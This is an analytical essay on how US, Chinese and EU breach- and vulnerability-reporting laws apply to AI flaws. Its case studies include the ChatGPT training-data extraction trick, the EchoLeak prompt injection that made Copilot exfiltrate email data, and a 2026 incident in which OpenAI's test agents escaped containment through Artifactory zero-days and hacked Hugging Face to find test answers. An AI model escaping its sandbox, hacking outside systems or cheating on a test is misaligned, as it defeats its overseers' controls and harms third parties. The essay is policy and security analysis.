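California lets a company delay notice for as long as it needs to find out how far the breach reached and to "restore the reasonable integrity of the data system". New York had a similar provision, but the New York State Legislature's *Laws of New York, 2024, Chapter 647* (2024) deleted it and introduced the 30-day limit on December 21, 2024. New York now allows a delay only if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation, so a company cannot delay notice on the ground that it would publicize an unfixed flaw.

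An unfixed flaw can therefore postpone notice in California but not in New York. If a developer discovers on March 1 that an attacker has taken users' medical records, it must notify New Yorkers by March 31 even if the attack still works. It could wait longer to notify Californians, but this would seldom help because New Yorkers could post their letters online.

California's exception also has limits. A company can often restore a system's integrity by switching off the vulnerable feature, well before it repairs the flaw. The word "reasonable" makes waiting for a perfect fix even harder to justify. If a developer has installed a filter that blocks most attacks, and retraining the model would take another six months, it could hardly argue that people must wait that long to learn that a stranger has their medical records. But a developer still searching thousands of leaked conversations has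 a good argument that it has not yet determined the scope of the breach.

Many AI companies hold data that belongs to their business customers. These suppliers get even less time, because California and New York both require them to tell the data's owner about a breach "immediately". New York adds an outer limit of 30 days. California's extra time for restoring the system applies to the owner's notice to residents, not to the supplier's notice to the owner. A developer whose assistant leaks a hospital's records must therefore tell the hospital at once, and the hospital must then notify its patients.

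In the hidden-text example, the developer learns on a Friday that many customers have had files stolen, and the finder shortens the embargo to seven days. Notices to New Yorkers are due on day 30, 23 days after the finder publishes, so the two periods do not conflict. They conflict when the finder never hears of the theft, or when the embargo has no fixed end, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for flaws in their own products.

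New York's penalties are modest. For a knowing or reckless violation, a court can impose $5,000 or up to $20 per missing notice, whichever is greater, with the per-notice total capped at $250,000. The state normally must sue within six years of the company discovering the breach, but this limit does not apply if the company "took steps to hide the breach". If a company cited an embargo to justify its silence, the state might use the embargo as evidence of such steps.

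### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, 2023, OpenAI made a change to its ChatGPT server that exposed a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. ChatGPT used the library to fetch users' details from a cache, over connections that many users shared. If ChatGPT cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user could receive it. Most of these mix-ups produced an error, but some gave one user another person's data, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

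Some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations and possibly the first message of a new one. Over about nine hours, the bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in that period. These included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few users' details had reached someone else.

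OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that Monday, sent the library's maintainers a patch as soon as it identified the bug, and told affected users that their payment information might have been exposed. The technical account it published the same week does not mention any report to a state official.

The ChatGPT exposure probably did not start a state breach-notification deadline, even though strangers saw private data. The last four digits of a card are not enough to use it, so they are unlikely to count as a card number under California's or New York's definition. A conversation title such as "Managing my diabetes" reveals medical information, but the laws also require a name or similar identifier, and OpenAI does not report that names appeared beside the titles. A conversation's first message could have started a deadline by itself if it gave both a name and a diagnosis.

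New York also excuses a company from notifying people if someone authorized to access the data disclosed it inadvertently and the company reasonably concludes that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. OpenAI could have argued that its server error was such a disclosure. The company must put its reasoning in writing and, if more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, send it to the attorney general within 10 days. The state may therefore learn about the flaw early even if the company does not notify users.

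In a breach notice, OpenAI could have written that a software error had shown some subscribers' billing details to other subscribers, without having to name the software library involved, redis-py. Its voluntary account identified the library, the affected configuration and the sequence of events that caused the leak. OpenAI had a patch by then, but other companies used the same library, and the US vulnerability database soon listed a second flaw left by the incomplete first fix. The voluntary post therefore carried more risk for other companies using the library than a legal notice would have.

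### Training data extracted from ChatGPT

The next case involved the model itself. Language models memorize some of the text they learn from, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to recover it from ChatGPT. The team, from Google DeepMind and several universities, asked the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes stopped and produced unrelated text. The team compared this text with several terabytes of web pages and counted long word-for-word matches as memorized.

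The researchers spent about $200 on queries to extract more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data, and they estimated that a bigger budget would yield far more. About 17% of the outputs they tested for personal information contained memorized details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They found the flaw in July, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited the customary 90 days before publishing on November 28.

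Most of the recovered data falls outside the breach laws. A real person's name, phone number and email address can be sensitive, but neither California's law nor New York's lists that combination. If a passage had contained a name and a Social Security number, neither state's law would exclude the number just because it came from a public web page, since their exceptions cover only information lawfully available from government records.

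OpenAI would still have had strong arguments that no breach had occurred. The researchers used the product through its normal interface and did not enter a private database. It is also unclear whether a company "maintains" a record that exists only as a pattern in a model's weights. The best argument is probably that repeating something already on the web does not compromise its confidentiality. That argument would fail for a model trained on private data, such as a hospital's patient notes, because extraction would reveal information the public could not already find.

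If such an extraction did count as a breach, today's rules would conflict with a 90-day embargo. If the deadline ran from August 30, notices to New Yorkers would be due on September 29, 60 days before publication. The developer would also struggle to reach people who appear in the training data but have never been customers. In that case, both states allow "substitute notice", which means emailing anyone whose address the company has, posting the notice on its website and informing major statewide media. A small leak of training data could therefore be announced more publicly than a large leak of customer records.

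Even without mentioning the repeated word, the announcement would reveal that outsiders had made ChatGPT release personal information from its training data. Because the queries cost so little, other people would soon have tried to do the same. OpenAI also could not simply have fixed the flaw before the notices went out. Blocking requests to repeat a word forever is easy, but the memorized text remains in the model, and another prompt may extract it.

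### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and documents to answer questions. An attacker could email the worker instructions written for Copilot. When the worker later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker, without the worker clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

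Researchers at Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim published its report on June 11. Microsoft issued an advisory the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The repair took so long partly because of how AI systems behave. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected app, but the assistant was too unpredictable and there were too many routes. The company had a fix ready by April, then found related vulnerabilities in May and delayed the release. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, considered the total time very long for a flaw of this kind.

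Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports the company's position that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. On those facts, no state breach deadline started, and the embargo ran to its end. That conclusion depends largely on Microsoft's own review, because victims are unlikely to notice an attack that requires no click.

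If Microsoft had discovered on February 3, 2025, that an attacker had used EchoLeak to copy a clinic's patient records, it would have had to tell the clinic immediately. If it had done so that day, the clinic would have had to notify patients in New York by March 5, at least several weeks before Microsoft had a fix and 98 days before Aim published its findings. California still had its flexible standard at the time, so the clinic might have argued for waiting to notify patients there until Microsoft had restored the system.

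The notices to patients would not have revealed how the attack worked. In New York, the clinic would have had to list the kinds of data taken but would not have had to mention Copilot. Microsoft's warning to the clinic would have carried a greater risk of revealing the flaw, because the clinic would have asked what had happened and whether to switch Copilot off. If hundreds of customers had been affected, Microsoft would have had to share some details of the attack with hundreds of organizations that had never agreed to an embargo.

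### When a researcher's own access is a breach

In all these examples, someone other than the finder takes the data, but sometimes the finder takes it while proving the flaw. Suppose a researcher tests an assistant's memory feature and it shows her a stranger's tax return, including a name and Social Security number. She stops, saves a screenshot as evidence and reports the flaw by email that evening. Her email begins the embargo, and the company may also learn of a breach from it.

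California and New York both have a good-faith exception, but it covers only an "employee or agent" of the business who obtains the data for the business's purposes. A hired tester would normally qualify, but an independent researcher probably would not. An agent acts on a company's behalf and under its control, while most bug hunters choose their own targets and methods. The exception also no longer applies if the person discloses the data further without authorization, so it would not cover a hired tester who published the screenshot.

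The company's better argument is that the access was not "unauthorized". A bug bounty permits researchers to test, and its terms may expressly cover data they come across by accident, as Anthropic's do. A researcher who keeps to such terms has a reasonable claim to authorization, though it is less clear that a company can consent for the stranger whose tax return she saw. The argument is much weaker if she found the flaw outside any bounty, or went on to download 1,000 more returns.

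Massachusetts has a broader good-faith exception. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Mass. Gen. Laws. Ann. Ch. 93H*, it extends to any "person or agency" acting for its own lawful purposes, so it could cover an independent researcher. The definition of a breach also requires a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud, which a careful researcher does not create. But a company must also give notice if it knows that an "unauthorized person" acquired a resident's personal information. This second trigger mentions neither good faith nor risk, so the company may have to give notice even when the exception applies.

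Treating such access as a breach has practical drawbacks. The stranger faces little danger from someone who reported the problem and deleted the screenshot, and a notification letter may cause needless alarm. Companies may also become hostile to researchers whose reports create legal duties. But the stranger has only the company's word that the finder was honest, and the company has an interest in believing that.

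Uber abused that discretion. In 2016, two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers, and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. It didn't notify the affected drivers until November 2017, and the next year it paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury later convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected the argument that the agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access.

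The hackers were extortionists, so the case does not decide what a company owes after an honest researcher's test. But it does make it risky for a company to rely on permission it grants only after the access. If a researcher has seen listed data without clear permission in advance, the cautious course is to treat the researcher's email as notification of a breach. In New York, the company then has 30 days to notify the person whose data the researcher saw, whether or not it has fixed the flaw. The notice can be brief. For instance, the company could write that an outside researcher viewed one document and has confirmed deleting it.

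A finder can usually avoid exposing real personal data by creating two test accounts, filling one with invented records and showing that the other can reach them. This doesn't work for memorized training data, because nobody can predict what a model will reproduce. Researchers who study memorization can limit the harm by automatically searching outputs for the types of data listed in state breach laws, promptly deleting any they find and sending the developer only what is needed to confirm the flaw.

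## Rules that require reporting the flaw itself: China since 2021 and the EU since September 2026

A US breach notice or SEC filing can usually leave out how an attack worked. China and the European Union require companies to report the vulnerability itself, China within two days of discovery and the EU within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Their experience is therefore the best available evidence on whether flaws described to officials before they are fixed will end up with attackers, a common objection to US deadlines. China's rule has been in force for five years and the EU's for less than three months.

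### China's two-day deadline

Three Chinese agencies issued the rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that learns of a flaw in its own hardware or software must verify it, arrange a repair and report it within two days on a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still gives two days as the limit. The Stack reports that the company must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope.

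The reporting period starts even if nobody has exploited the flaw. In the earlier hidden-text example, a researcher writes to the developer on Monday and a criminal first uses the trick on Thursday. A developer subject to the Chinese rule would have to file by Wednesday, when most US laws would not yet require anything. The rule presumably covers bugs in AI applications, since those are software, but it is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability.

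The rule encourages independent finders to file reports but does not require it. They may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter jointly with the provider and report it to the industry and police ministries, which control the publication. During "major national events", finders need the police ministry's approval to publish at all. They also may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher whose jailbreak works on five US models could write to all five developers, but could not ask CERT/CC to coordinate them. The rule tightens embargoes on public disclosure while ensuring that the government learns of the flaw.

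China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rule is meant to prevent leaks and explicitly supports reporting flaws to foreign providers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Fines for companies that fail to file are low, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), but the government can penalize a company in other ways.

### Log4Shell and Alibaba Cloud

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to record their activity. An attacker could run code on a program's server by getting the program to log a specially written line of text. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Alibaba told the Chinese industry ministry 19 days later, on December 13, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

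The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud on sharing cyber-threat information and planned to reassess it after six months. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), citing state-backed media, attributed the suspension to the company's failure to report the flaw promptly. The ministry had heard about the flaw from a third party. The Board could not confirm the reason for the suspension. When it asked, a Chinese diplomat read a statement that called Alibaba's discovery and its report to Apache "worthy of recognition", and would not answer further questions.

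It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule. The Board reads the two-day duty as covering a company's own products, which would include Alibaba products that contained Log4j. Others think the duty covers flaws a company finds in anyone's software. The South China Morning Post wrote that the law only "encourages" companies to tell the government first. Whatever the text requires, a Chinese company that saw Alibaba's treatment has a reason to file early. The Board feared that the sanction would deter researchers from coordinated disclosure.

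Log4Shell is weak evidence on whether government filings leak, because Alibaba filed only after the flaw was public. Apache had decided an embargo was impractical for such a widely used component, and its developers worked on the fix in public from November 29. On December 9, a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted screenshot of an exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought the company had probably worked out the flaw from Apache's test version of the fix, but could not verify this. Apache released the finished fix the next day.

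The Board also searched classified and public information for earlier attacks. The only activity it found was in the first days of December and resembled someone testing the engineer's own demonstration. It found no sign that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before December 9. Less than two hours after the flaw became public, one technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable systems.

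### What happens to flaws after a company files them

The most detailed account of the Chinese system comes from Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The rule requires the industry ministry to share filings with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national cyber-emergency center. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database with partner organizations that receive its reports. These partners include:

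- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the US insurer Anthem
- a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to carry out and stop advanced attacks

The rule's text and published lists of partners document this route. Cary and Del Rosso infer that these organizations then use the filings to attack others, arguing that bodies with offensive missions would be negligent not to. They also cite Microsoft, which saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect and called the rule a "likely" cause. But they accept that less than a year of data does not establish a trend. Nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory filing to an attack.

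The increase could have other causes, because Chinese intelligence has other sources of flaws. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, and 151 security companies must submit flaws to it to keep their membership. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that the companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Four years before the rule, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) examined that database in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* and found evidence that the ministry delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them first. Insurance Journal reports that leaked chat records from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon also mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest. Given this history, the agencies probably at least examine the mandatory filings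 for flaws they could use in attacks.

The rule may also have reduced the warnings that companies receive. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the industry ministry had been passing its filings on to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once patches came out. One foreign company told them that it filed its own flaws with the ministry but received no reports in return, and that far fewer reports now reached it from China. This account comes from a single anonymous company, and CNCERT/CC may be publishing less for bureaucratic reasons.

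### Microsoft's limits on early sharing

Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products before it releases the patches, so they can prepare defenses. In July 2025, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 organizations, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft had notified these companies on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to July 7 and attributes some of them to Chinese state groups, though Beijing denies involvement.

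The timing led some experts to suspect a leak by a partner. Microsoft investigated but did not publish its findings, and its spokesperson mentioned "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal (2025). Others also knew about the weakness, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May.

Microsoft nevertheless changed its terms in July 2025 for partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These partners now receive a general written description of a flaw instead of code that demonstrates it, and only when the patch comes out. Previously, Chinese partners learned of flaws at least 24 hours before the public.

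Microsoft's decision shows that a reporting law can shrink the group of companies that a vendor trusts with embargoed flaws, so defenders in the affected country get their warnings later. The decision does not prove that China's rule caused a leak, since a partner can leak without any legal duty to report. In 2012, nine years before the rule, Microsoft accused a Chinese partner of breaking its nondisclosure agreement and exposing a serious Windows flaw. An AI developer that wants to warn its competitors about a shared jailbreak may likewise have to decide whether to include one that operates in China.

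### The EU's three reports

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting rules, in Article 14, have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of its other rules will apply from December 2027. The Act covers AI products that companies supply commercially as software or hardware able to connect to a device or network, such as phone apps and programming agents. It also covers the developer's cloud services that those products need to work. It generally doesn't cover chatbots that people use only through a website.

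A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A researcher's private report of an unexploited flaw therefore does not trigger the deadline, and neither does good-faith testing. The manufacturer files three reports, and the table shows what the act requires in each.

| Report | Due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The fact of exploitation and the EU countries where the product is available |
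| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General nature of the flaw and the attack; steps taken and steps users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Description of the flaw, its severity and impact; details of the fix; anything known about the attacker |

The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

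This order works well with an embargo because the manufacturer does not have to describe the flaw fully until users can protect themselves. In the hidden-text example, the developer learns of the attacks at noon on a Friday. Its early warning is due at noon on Saturday and its full notification at noon on Monday. If it installs a filter on Wednesday, its final report is due two weeks later, which is 12 days after the finder's shortened embargo ends.

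The last step is harder to apply to AI flaws. A filter that blocks most attacks is arguably a "mitigating measure", so the 14 days could start while a reworded attack still works. A developer that spent six months retraining its model would then have to describe a partly fixed flaw in the first weeks of that work.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, citing European Commission guidance from July 2026, says the duty also covers products that a manufacturer no longer supports. If the manufacturer never offers a fix or mitigation for an old product, the final report never falls due, and officials have only a general description of a flaw that will remain unfixed.

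The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it. This could end an embargo sooner than the filings do, since a warning to thousands of customers is hard to keep secret. The act lets officials tell users if the manufacturer does not do so in time.

### Warnings of leaks and the power to delay

In October 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the act, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the reporting duty. The draft required companies to report exploited vulnerabilities to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. The signatories warned that this would give dozens of government agencies access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which intruders might steal and governments might use for spying. They also feared that companies would be less willing to accept reports from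 researchers. They wanted the deadline to start only once a fix or other effective mitigation was public.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but spread the details over three reports and limited who receives them at first. A manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to the national cyber-emergency team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That team must then share it with the teams of other countries where the product is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

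The national team can delay this onward sharing on cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary, particularly if the manufacturer asks. The act expressly allows a delay while a vulnerability is going through coordinated disclosure. The Commission set more detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025. None of the US laws discussed so far lists an embargo as a reason to hold back a report.

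In "particularly exceptional circumstances", ENISA can receive a reduced version of the notification. The manufacturer must indicate that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country where it filed, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that someone has raised security grounds. These delays do not postpone the manufacturer's own report, so at least one government team always hears about the flaw within a day.

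ENISA opened the platform on September 11, 2026. By early December, there appeared to be no public count of notifications and no public report of a leak. Twelve weeks is too short to judge the system, and a leak would be hard to recognize because attackers already know about every flaw that companies must report. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028. Enforcement has barely begun, because as the act is worded, its fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover apply only from December 2027.

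### Break-ins at agencies that hold filings

Intruders can also steal filings from an agency that handles them properly. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, and copied test filings that contained companies' unpublished financial results. The SEC later alleged that traders used the results before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The intruders also had access to the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people. They are not known to have obtained any description of a software flaw, and Item 1.05, which requires companies to report cyber incidents, did not yet exist. The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but disclosed it only in September 2017, after finding that it might have led to illegal trading.

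In January 2024, an intruder spent up to three days in a CISA tool that held chemical plants' site security plans and assessments of each plant's weaknesses. Those contents make the tool a closer parallel to a store of vulnerability reports than EDGAR is. The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device, four days after CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect such devices against newly discovered flaws. CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied anything. It had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, but it could not rule out unauthorized access and notified the plants that June.

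Neither case shows a thief taking an unfixed software flaw from a company's mandatory filing. The best-known leak of flaws from a government involved the National Security Agency's hacking tools. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in 2016, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. The agency had collected the flaws for its own operations, so the leak shows the danger of a government stockpile rather than of reporting laws.

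Even if the government is never told about a flaw, an intruder can steal the information from the company repairing it, as happened at F5 with unfixed vulnerabilities. Giving the government a copy adds a second place to steal it from, and that place may hold information about many companies' flaws at once.

### How far the evidence applies to US reports

China's rule raises concern because it has three features that most US reporting laws lack. Companies must report flaws that no attacker has found, describe them technically, and submit them to a system that shares them with intelligence bodies. California and New York ask for a short statement about an incident that has already happened. A foreign spy who read that a model "disabled a monitoring tool and falsified a record" would learn that a weakness existed but would still have to find it. The main exception among US laws is CIRCIA, which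 requires a description of the exploited vulnerability, although its list of permitted uses does not include offensive hacking. The California and New York laws have no comparable list, and both allow officials to send reports to federal agencies.

The EU system is closer to US law than China's is, because its deadline also starts only after an attack. If ENISA's platform runs for several years without a known leak, its record will be better evidence for US lawmakers than anything from China. For now, the evidence supports keeping technical details out of early reports more strongly than abolishing the reports.

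Limiting a report to a brief outline does less to prevent attackers from exploiting an AI flaw than an ordinary software flaw. To exploit Log4j, an attacker needed to know which feature to target and how to write the malicious line. The sentence "the assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages" gives an attacker most of what they need, and a language model can help write the rest of the attack. A developer reporting such an incident could write that "outside content" had influenced the assistant, which is accurate but less useful to an attacker.

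Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy China's rule. They cite data from 2018 and 2019 showing that companies patched flaws about nine days after receiving a report, which left the government little time to make use of it. They concede that a shared database could help security companies detect attacks before a patch exists. That benefit may be larger for AI flaws, which often take months to repair. If New York uses its rulemaking power to require fuller technical accounts of incidents, it could make them due after a fix is available, as the EU does, instead of after a set number of days.

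## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Running as agents, the models got online through a zero-day vulnerability in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and supplies them to a company's other systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

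Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, OpenAI had the records showing whose models had done it, and JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had to fix flaws that could also expose its other customers. All three companies made public disclosures between July 16 and July 28. California officials later concluded that state law had not required OpenAI to report anything, so the case mostly shows what companies disclose when no deadline applies.

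### Who learned what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's public post and the technical report it published later, after its investigation; Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026); and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) and release notes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI reported a first Artifactory flaw, which its agents had used to take over its copy of the program | JFrog, privately |
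| July 8 | The agents began using a different Artifactory flaw to reach the internet | Apparently nobody at the time |
| July 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, within days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it | The public; Hugging Face also told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face learned only that a customer was concerned |
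| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its models' role, left the software unnamed and said a patch was in progress | The public |
| July 27 | JFrog confirmed the Artifactory flaws and released a fix | JFrog's customers and the public |
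| July 28 | OpenAI named Artifactory | The public |
| August 12 | JFrog fixed and published another flaw that the agents had exploited | JFrog's customers and the public |

Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion three days after it ended. The company had already closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, so it could describe the attack in general terms without exposing an open flaw. It was still checking whether the intrusion had reached customers' or partners' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

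The early post helped OpenAI recognize its part in the attack. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If Hugging Face had kept the intrusion secret until it could identify the intruder, the two companies might have taken longer to realize they were investigating the same event.

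Hugging Face also had to decide who could see the attack data during its investigation. It first tried to analyze the data with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on its own machines, so this analysis sent no data outside the company. Anyone who pastes details of an unfixed flaw into a hosted chatbot shares them with the chatbot's developer, which most embargo terms would forbid.

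### How the flaw stayed secret after the incident was public

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the software only as an internally hosted third-party program that fetches and stores packages. It said it had reported the zero-day to the vendor and was helping with a patch. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that Hugging Face published a much longer reconstruction on July 27. The passage Willison (2026) quotes from that reconstruction also describes the program's function without naming it.

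For six days, the public knew that AI models had escaped through an unfixed flaw in a certain type of product, but not which product. This partial disclosure resembled the outlines that Project Zero publishes before its deadlines. Attackers could have guessed that the product was Artifactory, because few products do this job and it is one of the best known, but they would still have had to find the flaw.

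JFrog released version 7.161.15 of Artifactory on July 27. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* describes the release as fixing several flaws that, in combination, could allow a critical attack on customers who had enabled anonymous access, which is off by default. Willison counted eight flaws in the release notes that JFrog credited OpenAI staff with finding. JFrog had already protected the customers whose copies it hosts, and it told the others to upgrade. OpenAI named Artifactory on July 28.

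But part of the embargo continued. OpenAI reports that from July 9 its agents also exploited a flaw now listed as CVE-2026-66384 in an attack on OpenAI's own test systems. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), JFrog reserved that number on July 25 and credited an OpenAI employee with the discovery. JFrog therefore knew of the flaw at least two days before its July 27 post. It fixed the flaw in version 7.161.16 on August 12, along with 20 others.

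Customers who upgraded promptly on July 27 ran a version with a known, previously exploited flaw for another 16 days. During that time, the public knew the product's name and that AI models had found several ways to attack it. The danger was probably moderate, since an attacker needed a valid login and the flaw's severity score was 5.3 out of 10. Still, JFrog's July 27 statement that it had released a fix for all customers was true only of the flaws it published that day.

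CISA added CVE-2026-66384 to its public catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on August 27 (SOCRadar, *CVE-2026-66384*, 2026), 49 days after OpenAI's agents first used it. CISA also added a Linux flaw at the same time (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had used that flaw on July 19, which may be why CISA added the two together.

JFrog has since become more guarded. By mid-September, it required customers to log in to get new self-hosted versions of Artifactory. This makes it harder for attackers to work out a flaw from its patch, though a malicious customer can still do so. An update on October 26 fixed several serious flaws, but JFrog withheld the details to protect customers who had not yet upgraded, a grace period similar to one that Project Zero has abandoned.

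Announcing the incident before disclosing the flaw had a clear benefit. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators that OpenAI's announcement led her company to review about 141,000 of its own test records. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and announced them on July 30. It could do this review knowing only that a model under test had attacked an outside company, without knowing that Artifactory was involved.

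If JFrog's other customers had learned on July 21 that the program was Artifactory, they could have restricted its internet access or watched it more closely. F5's customers were in a similar position in 2025, though they waited far longer and did not know that anything had happened.

### Where the accounts differ

On August 5, JFrog added to its post that OpenAI's system had been fully patched "less than two days after the first security event." JFrog did not say which event it meant, and neither obvious candidate fits well.

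The statement may refer to July 5, when OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI had a rebuilt copy running early the next day. However, OpenAI says the protections it added were removing shared credentials, blocking vulnerable functions and restricting requests, and doesn't mention installing a patch from JFrog. By July 8, the agents were using another flaw to get online. JFrog's security advisories offer some support for the July 5 reading. The flaw that best matches OpenAI's July 6 report affected only older versions than those affected by most of the other flaws in the July 27 batch, so JFrog had probably fixed it earlier.

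If JFrog meant the alert of July 19, OpenAI would have been fully patched by July 21. But on July 21 OpenAI wrote that it was still working with the vendor on a patch. It had started to cut its research systems off from Artifactory, which would have protected it without a patch. JFrog might have given OpenAI a private fix before the public release. Even so, it is hard to see how "fully patched" could include a flaw that JFrog fixed for other customers only on August 12.

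OpenAI's accounts also changed as it learned more. In the July 21 post, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The later report shows that the July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The alert came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also first called one of the models "pre-release," then said on July 28 that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release.

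The technical report also describes warnings that the July posts left out. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, yet OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

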